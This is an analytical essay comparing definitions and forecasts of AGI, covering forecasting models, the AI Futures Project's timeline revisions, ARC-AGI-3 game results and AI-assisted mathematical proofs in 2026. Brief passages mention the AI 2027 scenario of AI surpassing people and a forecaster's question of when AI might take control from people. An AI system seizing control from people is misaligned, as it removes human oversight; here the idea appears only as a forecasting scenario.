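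The 1911 and 1901 versions test different things. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and argued that gravity and acceleration can't be told apart within a small enough region. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers also knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, so a new theory could be checked against a known number. A system trained up to 1911 would therefore start with the problem already posed and a way to recognise the answer. A system trained only up to 1901 would have to work out for itself that ideas as basic as time needed rethinking. Hassabis has said he wants AI that comes up with its own conjectures, and the 1901 version is closer to that.

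Neither version would be easy to run. Text from before 1911 is a tiny fraction of what developers now train on, so a system might fail because it had read too little. Old books often survive in later editions, whose notes could reveal the answer. Someone would also have to decide how long the system gets, and whether it passes if it writes a million theories and checks them against Mercury's orbit to find the one that works.

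Passing the test wouldn't show that a system meets Hassabis's own definition either. A program built for physics could derive general relativity and still be very bad at running an office, which is the kind of unevenness he criticizes. Almost no physicist alive in 1911 could do what Einstein did, so a machine with ordinary human abilities would fail the test. It is best treated as a check for original scientific thought, the most demanding part of his definition. He has made the same point with Go, which AI plays better than any person, by asking whether a system could have invented the game.

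### One system under every definition

The best systems of late 2026 are a little like a hypothetical system that could prove theorems and write software better than anyone alive, but couldn't tidy a kitchen or learn a new job over several months as an employee does.

| Definition | Does the kitchen count against it? | Does the job count against it? | Is it AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis: all human cognitive abilities, consistently | Partly: seeing and planning are cognitive, gripping may not be | Yes | No |
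| Hassabis: the Einstein Test alone | No | No | Yes, if it also derives the theory |
| Musk in 2024: smarter than the smartest human | Unclear | Unclear | Arguable |
| Musk in 2026: superhuman at anything digital | No | Yes, if the job is digital | No |
| Brooks: everything people do with their brains | Yes | Yes | No |
| LeCun: human-level AI that handles new tasks with little training | Yes | Yes | No |

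The forecasters agree more about this system than their dates suggest. Its inability to learn a job rules it out as AGI under four of the six definitions, and only Musk's old wording and the Einstein Test leave room to include it. Its inability to do physical work in a kitchen matters much less. Even if robotics were completely solved, the system would still fail the same four definitions, whereas a system that could learn any job but do no physical work might pass Musk's 2026 version and, on a generous reading, Hassabis's.

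The imagined system would probably count as what Shane Legg calls "minimal AGI", so Legg's early date of 2028 and Hassabis's May forecast of 2030 could both be right because they refer to different systems.

### The dates on one scale

Two years, 2030 and 300 years are hard to compare because one is a calendar date and the others are horizons, and none comes with a full set of probabilities. A simple way to put them on one scale is to assume that AGI has the same chance, p, of arriving in every year that it hasn't yet arrived. The chance of still having no AGI after t years is then

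P(no AGI) = (1 − p)^t

The median, M, is the time at which this chance falls to one half, so

p = 1 − (1/2)^(1/M)

The illustration represents Hassabis's forecast as a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. Counted from late May 2026, that gives a median wait of 4.6 years and a yearly chance of about 14%. The illustration also treats Musk's two years and Brooks's 300 years as medians, counted from the same day.

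| View | Median | Yearly chance | AGI by the end of 2030 | No AGI by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 2 years | 29% | 80% | 81% |
| Hassabis | 4.6 years | 14% | 50% | 91% |
| Brooks | 300 years | 0.23% | 1% | 99.9% |

On this scale Hassabis is much closer to Musk than to Brooks. Musk's yearly chance is about twice Hassabis's, and Hassabis's is about 60 times Brooks's. The October forecast has a midpoint of two and a half years, which raises Hassabis's yearly chance to about 24%, two-thirds of the way from his May figure to Musk's.

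The last column shows that the absence of AGI by December 2026 is weak evidence about which view is right. The end of 2026 is about 0.6 years after the keynote, and a wait of at least that length was likely under all three views. Suppose someone was equally confident in each view in May. Multiplying each share by the probability of no AGI by the end of 2026 under that view, then rescaling to a total of 100%, gives Brooks 37%, Hassabis 34% and Musk 30%. If 2030 also ends without AGI, the same calculation gives Brooks 58%, Hassabis 30% and Musk 12%, which is still far from settling the matter in Brooks's favour. The abilities AI systems gained between May and December 2026 are much better evidence than the absence of AGI.

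If the chance of AGI arriving is the same every year, each year without it moves the median date a year later, so someone who says "two years" every year isn't necessarily being evasive. With a two-year median, the chance of no AGI in the 28 months between Musk's forecasts of April 2024 and August 2026 was about 45%. This defence doesn't help Musk much, because he named deadlines and one of them passed.

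The calculation treats the forecasts as more precise than the forecasters made them. Neither Musk nor Brooks gave a median, and Brooks may well think that the chance is close to zero until someone has the missing idea and much higher afterwards. If Hassabis's May range of 2029 to 2031 is taken literally, it leaves no chance of AGI in 2026, and the months since his keynote provide no evidence about whether he is right.

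The yearly chance could also rise as research advances. If it grows in proportion to the time since May 2026, the formula becomes

P(no AGI) = (1/2)^((t/M)²)

With the same medians, the chance that 2026 ends without AGI is then 94% on Musk's view and 99% on Hassabis's. The early months distinguish the two views even less.

### What larger groups of forecasters expect

Metaculus is a website that combines probabilities submitted by members of the public. To count as the first general AI in its long-running question, a single system must be able to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer expert-level questions in many subjects, solve programming problems and assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. The imagined system would fail because it couldn't assemble the car. Longterm Wiki gives Metaculus's forecast for AGI as 25% by 2027 and 50% by 2031, compared with a median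 50 years away in 2020. The newer figures were in circulation by April 2026 and are probably older, so they can't reflect its forecasters' reactions to that autumn's results.

The largest survey to ask AI researchers for dates, run by AI Impacts in 2023, had 2,778 respondents who had published at leading conferences and journals. It used two definitions. High-level machine intelligence is AI that can, without help, "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." Full automation of labour arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions require only that the machines be feasible, not that anyone has adopted them.

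The combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, if science continued without disruption. It gave full automation of labour a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably fill almost every occupation. The 69-year gap between two similar goals therefore suggests that the answers depend heavily on the wording. A survey of 738 respondents a year earlier had put the two medians at 2060 and 2164, so one year of progress brought them forward by 13 and 48 years.

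The answers on high-level machine intelligence fit a constant yearly chance quite well. A 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047 both work out to about 3% a year, roughly a fifth of Hassabis's figure in the table.

The Forecasting Research Institute used a more detailed definition in its survey of April and May 2026, whose median year was 2050. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks they do. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The comparison is with people's performance in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise if professionals improve by using AI. A footnote gives a stricter version, in which AI must beat the best human performance on the vast majority of such tasks. The imagined system wouldn't need to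 do kitchen work to meet the survey's definition, but it would probably still fail, because many office jobs depend on what people learn over months.

The median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the experts thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the median moves to around 2057, when the experts' figures give a 62.5% chance that AGI has arrived if it arrives before 2100 at all (80% of 62.5% is 50%). The later date is approximate because the calculation combines two medians that may come from different people.

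80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed forecasts from five kinds of expert and found that every group had moved its dates earlier in recent years. It judged none of the forecasts especially reliable and concluded that they neither establish nor rule out AGI before 2030.

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months typically took six to 18. The superforecasters may have adjusted since, because in the institute's survey they expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts' date.

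AI Forecast Ledger gives the optimists a much worse record. By September 2026, only one of its five settled forecasts had come true, the gold medal at the mathematical olympiad. But it collects what it calls the loudest predictions, and it counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd counts it as a small error. If Hassabis's October forecast of two to three years were too short by as much as the forecasts Todd examined, AGI would arrive in two to nine years, between late 2028 and late 2035. This range is a rough guide at best, because Todd's rule comes from much shorter forecasts.

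### The AI Futures Project's changes of mind

The AI Futures Project is a small research group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people. Its forecasts are unusually useful because its members define several milestones and publish every revision to their views.

An Automated Coder is an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The next milestone is a Superhuman AI Researcher, so good that the company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. The group uses "AGI" for a third milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The imagined system would qualify as an Automated Coder but not as a TED-AI.

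The table gives the median dates for TED-AI from the group's two longest-serving forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. The forecasts up to January 2026 come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The last row follows from the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which puts the April medians about a year and a half earlier.

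| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The dates moved later through 2025, when progress was slower than in the scenario and the group corrected its model. Several newspapers exaggerated the change in January by reporting that the group had delayed AGI from 2027. They compared 2027, the most likely single year in the scenario, with medians and other summary figures from the new model. The most likely year can come long before the median. With the constant 14% yearly chance used above for Hassabis, the most likely year is always the next one, but the median is more than four years away.

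In April 2026 the dates moved closer again, mainly because of METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long that task length takes to double from five and a half months to four. He also lowered the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need to handle, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

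By August the group preferred another measure, the speed-up that AI gives to software engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that the speed-up beyond normal human pace grows exponentially. If u is the current speed-up, U the speed-up at which an Automated Coder exists and D the doubling time, the wait is

wait = D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2, a required speed-up of 20 and a doubling time of five months. That gives 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, and a date of May 2028. Raising the required speed-up to 32 adds less than four months. The current speed-up matters much more, since using Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04, from a METR study, moves the date to spring 2030. Anthropic's employees reported a speed-up of about 4, but people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them.

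After weighing other evidence, the three authors gave their median dates for an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo chose November 2027, Halstead January 2029 and Lifland January 2030. They were less confident than those dates suggest. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would not have arrived by the end of October 2070.

Less than three months later, METR's report from inside Anthropic changed their minds again. Dividing METR's twofold acceleration by the 1.2-fold pace it implied without AI implies that AI made progress 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even their most aggressive August forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. On 10 November, all of them expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and the chances they gave of TED-AI before 2028 ranged from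 35% to 65%. On the constant-chance scale, that is between 31% and 60% a year, higher than the figure for Musk.

The forecast relies heavily on one estimate, which METR itself called a guess, but several simpler extrapolations gave similar dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher, from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Most of these methods use Anthropic's data about its own models and staff, so they are less independent than they look. The forecasters also couldn't determine why their earlier model had been so wrong, which is a reason to expect more large revisions in either direction.

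Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as expected rather than only possible. He also asks "Time until what?", and separates the date when someone develops a given AI from the dates when it affects the physical world or takes control from people. He adds that small changes in the rate of an exponential process can move any of these dates a lot.

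Since August the AI Futures Project has forecast only what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible. A government pause could therefore delay AGI without proving the forecast wrong. The institute's experts did not work from that assumption, so some of their later dates may reflect obstacles that the AI Futures Project leaves out.

Different definitions can't explain the rest of the gap. TED-AI has to match the best experts, a higher standard than beating nine professionals in ten, so it should take longer to build. Yet Lifland and colleagues give it roughly even odds before 2028, while the institute's panel gives a median of 2050 for the easier goal. The panel did require a commercial product at a reasonable price, but that could explain only a few years, and the panel answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic. The larger disagreement is about what happens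 once AI can do AI research. Mowshowitz expects TED-AI to follow quickly, because those AIs would build it. That is plausible for work they can practise on a computer, but an AI that has to learn how a hospital or a law firm runs may still need months of experience there.

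## Can current systems solve problems that are new to them?

LeCun defines intelligence as the ability to solve new problems without prior training, and he says current LLMs lack it. Hassabis's forecast depends on much the same ability, because a system that could only repeat what it had practised would not meet his definition of AGI. In 2026, AI systems beat a test of unfamiliar games and settled several famous open questions in mathematics and computer science. Many people find the games easy despite never having played anything like them. The mathematics is extremely hard, but the systems had trained extensively on the subject.

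### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The AI researcher François Chollet created the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system picks up new skills. It used static puzzles, in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule and the solver applies it to another grid. The third version, released in March 2026, uses games. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 games, which the foundation's own studio designed. The public can play 25, and the foundation keeps the rest private so that developers can't train on them.

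The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press one of five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until it acts. Nobody tells the player what the shapes are, what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go". The only prior knowledge they require is what nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist and can block one another. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

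The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If a typical successful person completes a level in h actions and the AI takes a, then

level score = (h / a)²

up to a maximum of 115%. An AI that needs twice as many actions as a person therefore scores 25%. The official test stops it at five times the human number, where the score would be 4%. Thinking doesn't count as an action, however long it takes. Later levels count for more, so in a game of five levels the last is worth a third of the score and the first only a fifteenth. An AI that completes four of the five can score at most 67% for the game, and the final result is the average over all games.

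The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, which is true of people as a group. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept the game if at least two of them finished every level, though in many games six or more did. The human figure for each level is roughly the median among the people who completed it. Someone picked at random would probably fail several games, so an AI that scores 100% has outperformed the average person.

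### Learning a game

In the game s5i5, coloured mechanisms lengthen, shorten or rotate when the player clicks certain cells. A new player has to discover this by clicking and comparing the grid before and after. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reproduces some of the notes that Astra, OpenAI's September 2026 model, wrote as it played. One entry, "14+=(59,11)", means that clicking the cell at (59,11) lengthens the mechanism of colour 14. Other entries give the cell that shortens the mechanism of colour 9 and the cell that rotates a mechanism.

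Once Astra had worked out the controls, it could plan. It wrote its notes and plans in a shorthand it had invented during the game. Its notes for level 8 list the mechanisms' current lengths and how far one of them has turned. In a plan from the same point, Astra would extend colour 8 to length 3, retract colour 10 to 2 and then shorten colour 8 to 1.

In another game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code. Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added the rules of combat and a model of how the patrols moved. Another program compared the predictions with what happened on the screen.

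These examples count against LeCun's view that LLM-based agents act without predicting the consequences. Astra's programs predict how the game will change in response to its actions, so they are a world model in the ordinary sense. LeCun could answer that a few lines of code can describe a small game exactly but can't describe a kitchen. That objection is fair, but it is a narrower claim than saying such systems have no world model.

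### From under 1% to 100%

| Month of 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the developer's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.4% | – |
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

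The best score in March was close to zero. On the 55 games used to test commercial models, an AI would score 0.5% if it completed the first level of about four games as efficiently as a person and failed everything else. The July figure comes from Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, and the score for Fable 5.2 from Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, but that users were still reporting failures. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, stresses that it reached 100% only with the adapted setup.

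Chollet wrote in February that models would master the test in about a year, or sooner if the big laboratories targeted it, according to a reply to the Hacker News user intenex. GPT-6 Astra took less than seven months with the adapted setup. But no model had mastered the test on the standard setup by early December, so his forecast could still turn out about right.

With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had also expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it won. It writes that a frontier model generally plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands a game.

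Astra cost around 20 times as much as the human testers. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the testers received about $13 per game attempted and a $5 bonus for each one they finished. The score doesn't reflect this difference because it counts only actions, and an AI can do a great deal of computation between actions. The cost hardly matters for deciding whether an AI can solve a new problem, but it does matter for Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficiency.

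### What the test setup adds

GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores come from the same model run in different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that determines what it retains between moves and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, uses the developer's own memory features, which for Astra preserve its private reasoning from one move to the next and condense a long conversation.

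OpenAI had objected in July that the official harness then in use discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action and cut off the oldest part of the conversation. OpenAI trains its models to use both, and says that turning on two settings tripled the model's score. ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard setup to keep comparisons fair, The Decoder reported.

GPT-6 Astra's results at different levels of reasoning show how much memory matters.

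| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapted setup, the amount of reasoning made almost no difference. With reasoning turned off (last row), there should be little private reasoning to preserve, yet the adapted setup still raised the score by more than 60 points. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from keeping a fuller record of the game. On the standard setup, low reasoning effort oddly scored worse than none, possibly because a model with reasoning turned off works through the problem in its visible reply, which it keeps.

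The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the gap as a reason to discount the higher score. I think the headline goes too far, because the adapted setup contains no rules, hints or strategies for the games. It lets Astra remember what it has seen and thought, as the human testers could. The 100% is the fairer measure of whether an AI system can work out an unfamiliar game. The standard score is still useful for comparing models, and it shows that Astra is not very good at choosing what to write down when its notes are all it can keep. People would have trouble under that limit too, but most would probably learn to take better notes.

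Other harnesses do supply a strategy. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying three public games. In a variant of another game, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but in a different game the model scored 0% with or without it. Zeng and colleagues built a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test them against what happens and plan with them. They report a score of 99% on the public games, using Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Both results depend partly on the researchers' ideas about how to play. The public games are also easier than the private ones, and the foundation has released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. Astra's result is much stronger because it came from the semi-private games, without a strategy written by people.

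### How unfamiliar the games were

A developer could still have prepared a model by training it on thousands of similar games. Chollet and his colleagues think something like this happened with the two earlier tests. In *ARC-AGI-3* they describe how Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given grids of numbers, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC-AGI uses those colours for those numbers, but nobody had mentioned the test or its colours in the prompt, so the model had evidently learned a lot about the test during training.

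The foundation tried to prevent a repeat by giving the private games different rules from the public ones. It also rejected games too similar to each other. The designers treated two games as probably too alike if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Practice on imitation games could still teach a model useful habits, such as trying each key once and watching what moves. But people bring similar habits from video games, and the model must still discover each game's rules.

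*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) gives further evidence from a much smaller system, an agent built on an open Chinese model that ran offline on one graphics chip. The agent tested guesses about a game with short bursts of actions, then saved the confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the 2026 competition without training its weights on any of the test games. Unlike Astra's setup, the agent was designed for ARC-AGI, and one of the submissions used weights with additional reinforcement learning. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices working together. Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.56%. The same team had won a 2025 preview of the test, which had only three hidden games, scoring 12.58% with a program that mainly learned which actions changed the screen.

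The games are also short, with successful attempts taking human testers a median of 8.1 minutes. The test therefore measures learning over minutes and gives little evidence of whether a model can learn a job over several months, which Hassabis and LeCun both think is beyond current systems. Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). ARC Prize, whose post Chollet reviewed before publication, declined to call Astra AGI and pointed out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

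### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A straight row of points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with unit spacing gives nearly 2n. Erdős found that a grid with carefully chosen spacing does slightly better, because many pairs of points are then the same distance apart. The number of pairs in his grids is n^k, where k is a little above 1 and falls towards 1 as n grows. He conjectured that k falls to 1 even for the best possible arrangements.

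An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026. There are arrangements of more and more points for which the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount. Even if that amount is tiny, such arrangements eventually beat Erdős's grids by any given factor. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported that month. People had posed the question, but nobody had found the model's answer in 80 years.

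### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The second result concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies every condition in a list. Each condition involves three variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With n variables there are 2^n choices, so trying them all soon becomes impossible. Researchers had found faster methods, but their running time still grew exponentially with n. In 1999 the computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that this must be true of every method. Their proposal, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, became a standard assumption in proofs that other problems are hard.

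In October 2026 AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis by finding algorithms for 3-SAT that run in time 2^o(n), where n is the number of variables and o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n. If the exponent were n divided by its logarithm to base 2, for example, a problem with 1,000 variables would take about 2^100 steps instead of 2^1,000, which is still far too many for any computer. The refutation leaves open the more famous question of P versus NP, which asks whether problems like 3-SAT can be solved in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

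Of the three results, this one has the clearest evidence of a system working alone. Anthropic (2026) reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI released its refutation ten days later, with a computer-checked proof. Fortnow (2026) notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The discovery is hard to attribute to luck, because two laboratories' systems made it in the same month after 27 years in which nobody had.

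### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about prime numbers, which thin out as numbers get larger but do so irregularly. A smooth formula called the logarithmic integral, li(x), gives a good estimate of how many primes there are up to x. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the errors in such estimates to the points where a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero. He conjectured that, apart from a well-understood set, all these points lie on a single line. If they do, then for any x of at least 2,657,

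error in the estimate < √x × ln(x) / 8π

There are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion. The formula allows an error of up to about 1.1 million, and the actual error is about 38,000. Checking larger numbers this way could never prove that the bound always holds.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. People had more influence on this result than on the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Alpöge says he steered the work, first to an easier version of the mathematics and then to a setting in which two ideas might combine (summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof also covers a more general version of the hypothesis.

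Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) says in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, that was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September.

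Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but people still have to check that it proves the right statement. Yates (2026) raised this problem in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, published on the day of the announcement. If someone had defined the zeta function wrongly, for instance, a valid proof could be about a different function. By the next day, independent mathematicians had run the proof through several checking programs, and two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library had endorsed it as a proof of the classical hypothesis.

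Nobody can read it as an explanation, though. Alpöge tried to produce a version in ordinary mathematical prose, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

### Could the systems have relied on what they had learned?

The systems could not have recalled the answers, because nobody knew them. The two refutations are especially hard to explain as recall, because much of the published work on 3-SAT treated the Exponential Time Hypothesis as a working assumption. A system that only repeated its training text would have favoured the hypothesis, but these systems found algorithms that contradicted it. This is a strong example of intelligence, if intelligence means knowing what to do when no one has shown you.

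LeCun has a partial answer, since he makes an exception for programs and proofs, where developers can train on answers that a computer has checked. Chollet and his colleagues made a similar argument in March, saying that reasoning models can automate work where they have enough background knowledge and an exact way to check answers, but remain limited in unfamiliar fields. All three results meet both conditions, so they don't show that AI could do equally original work in history or management, where no program can check the answers.

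But the proofs are still new, even if the exception explains how the systems became good at them. Astra also had to work out the rules and goal of each ARC-AGI-3 game while playing, which weakens the argument that AI succeeds only on familiar problems. A test with a fixed set of games also counts every failure, whereas in mathematics successes attract far more attention than failures. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 controls robots better than earlier models, even on tasks it was never explicitly trained for.

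LeCun's better argument is about the amount of prior training. By his figures, a typical LLM has read about 13,000 times as much as a person could in a 30-year career. A mathematician reaches the frontier of the subject after reading a tiny fraction of that amount. People learn far more from each page than LLMs do, and the results of 2026 don't change this.

Taken strictly, though, "without prior training" excludes people too. Alpöge had been drawn to the Riemann hypothesis since his student days and had years of training in number theory. The adults who played ARC-AGI-3 had decades of experience with objects, pictures and, in many cases, video games. Even babies expect objects to continue existing, and the test's designers relied on such shared knowledge. LeCun's looser version at Brown, which allows "minimal training", would still exclude every adult if it counted everything a system has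 ever learned. It is fairer if it counts only training on the new task. People can pass that version, and so can Astra, at least in small games.

A real disagreement remains once the wording is clear. Anyone who wants to understand intelligence has good reason to care that LLMs need so much data, and LeCun may well be right that a better design would need much less. But Hassabis's forecast is about what a system will be able to do around 2030, so a system that learned inefficiently but could then handle any new intellectual task would still meet his definition.

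### From proving conjectures to making theories

Hassabis's Einstein Test is harder than solving stated problems because the system has to come up with the theory itself. All three results began with questions that people asked in 1859, 1946 and 1999. The two theoretical physics problems that Mowshowitz says Fable 5.2 solved were also already open.

A stated conjecture helps a solver a lot by identifying something worth knowing and making clear what would count as an answer. Einstein had no such statement to prove when he began work on general relativity. He had to decide that gravity and the shape of space belonged in the same theory, and choose which older ideas to give up. An AI that proves a million theorems might never make such a choice, because a checking program can determine whether a proof is correct but not whether a question is interesting.

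The distinction isn't completely clear-cut. Hard proofs often require new concepts, and refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis required inventing an algorithm. Alpöge's account also shows that people and AI can share the work of framing a problem. But Alpöge himself chose to move to a different mathematical setting, and that choice is closer to what Hassabis has in mind than any single step of the proof.

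The length of the Riemann proof is another reason not to treat it as a theory. General relativity is valuable partly because a few equations explain the orbit of Mercury, the bending of starlight and much else. A proof of a quarter of a million pages can show that the hypothesis is true without giving a short reason why. Shorter proofs may follow, as they did for 3-SAT, and an AI may find them.

The simple games come closer to Hassabis's demand in one respect. Without being given a conjecture to test, Astra had to decide what the objects were, guess the laws that governed them and write those laws in a compact notation, much as a physicist does. But a designer had made sure that each game had a small set of exact rules that a person could find in about twenty minutes. Physicists have no such guarantee about nature, and some wrong theories fit the available observations for centuries.

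Chollet and his colleagues wrote in March that machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still well out of reach. Since then AI has passed their test and solved problems that generations of mathematicians could not, but none of these results is a new theory of the kind they meant. ARC Prize is now considering how to test for open-ended innovation. A good sign would be an AI proposing, unprompted, a conjecture that mathematicians then chose to spend years on, as they have with the Riemann hypothesis.
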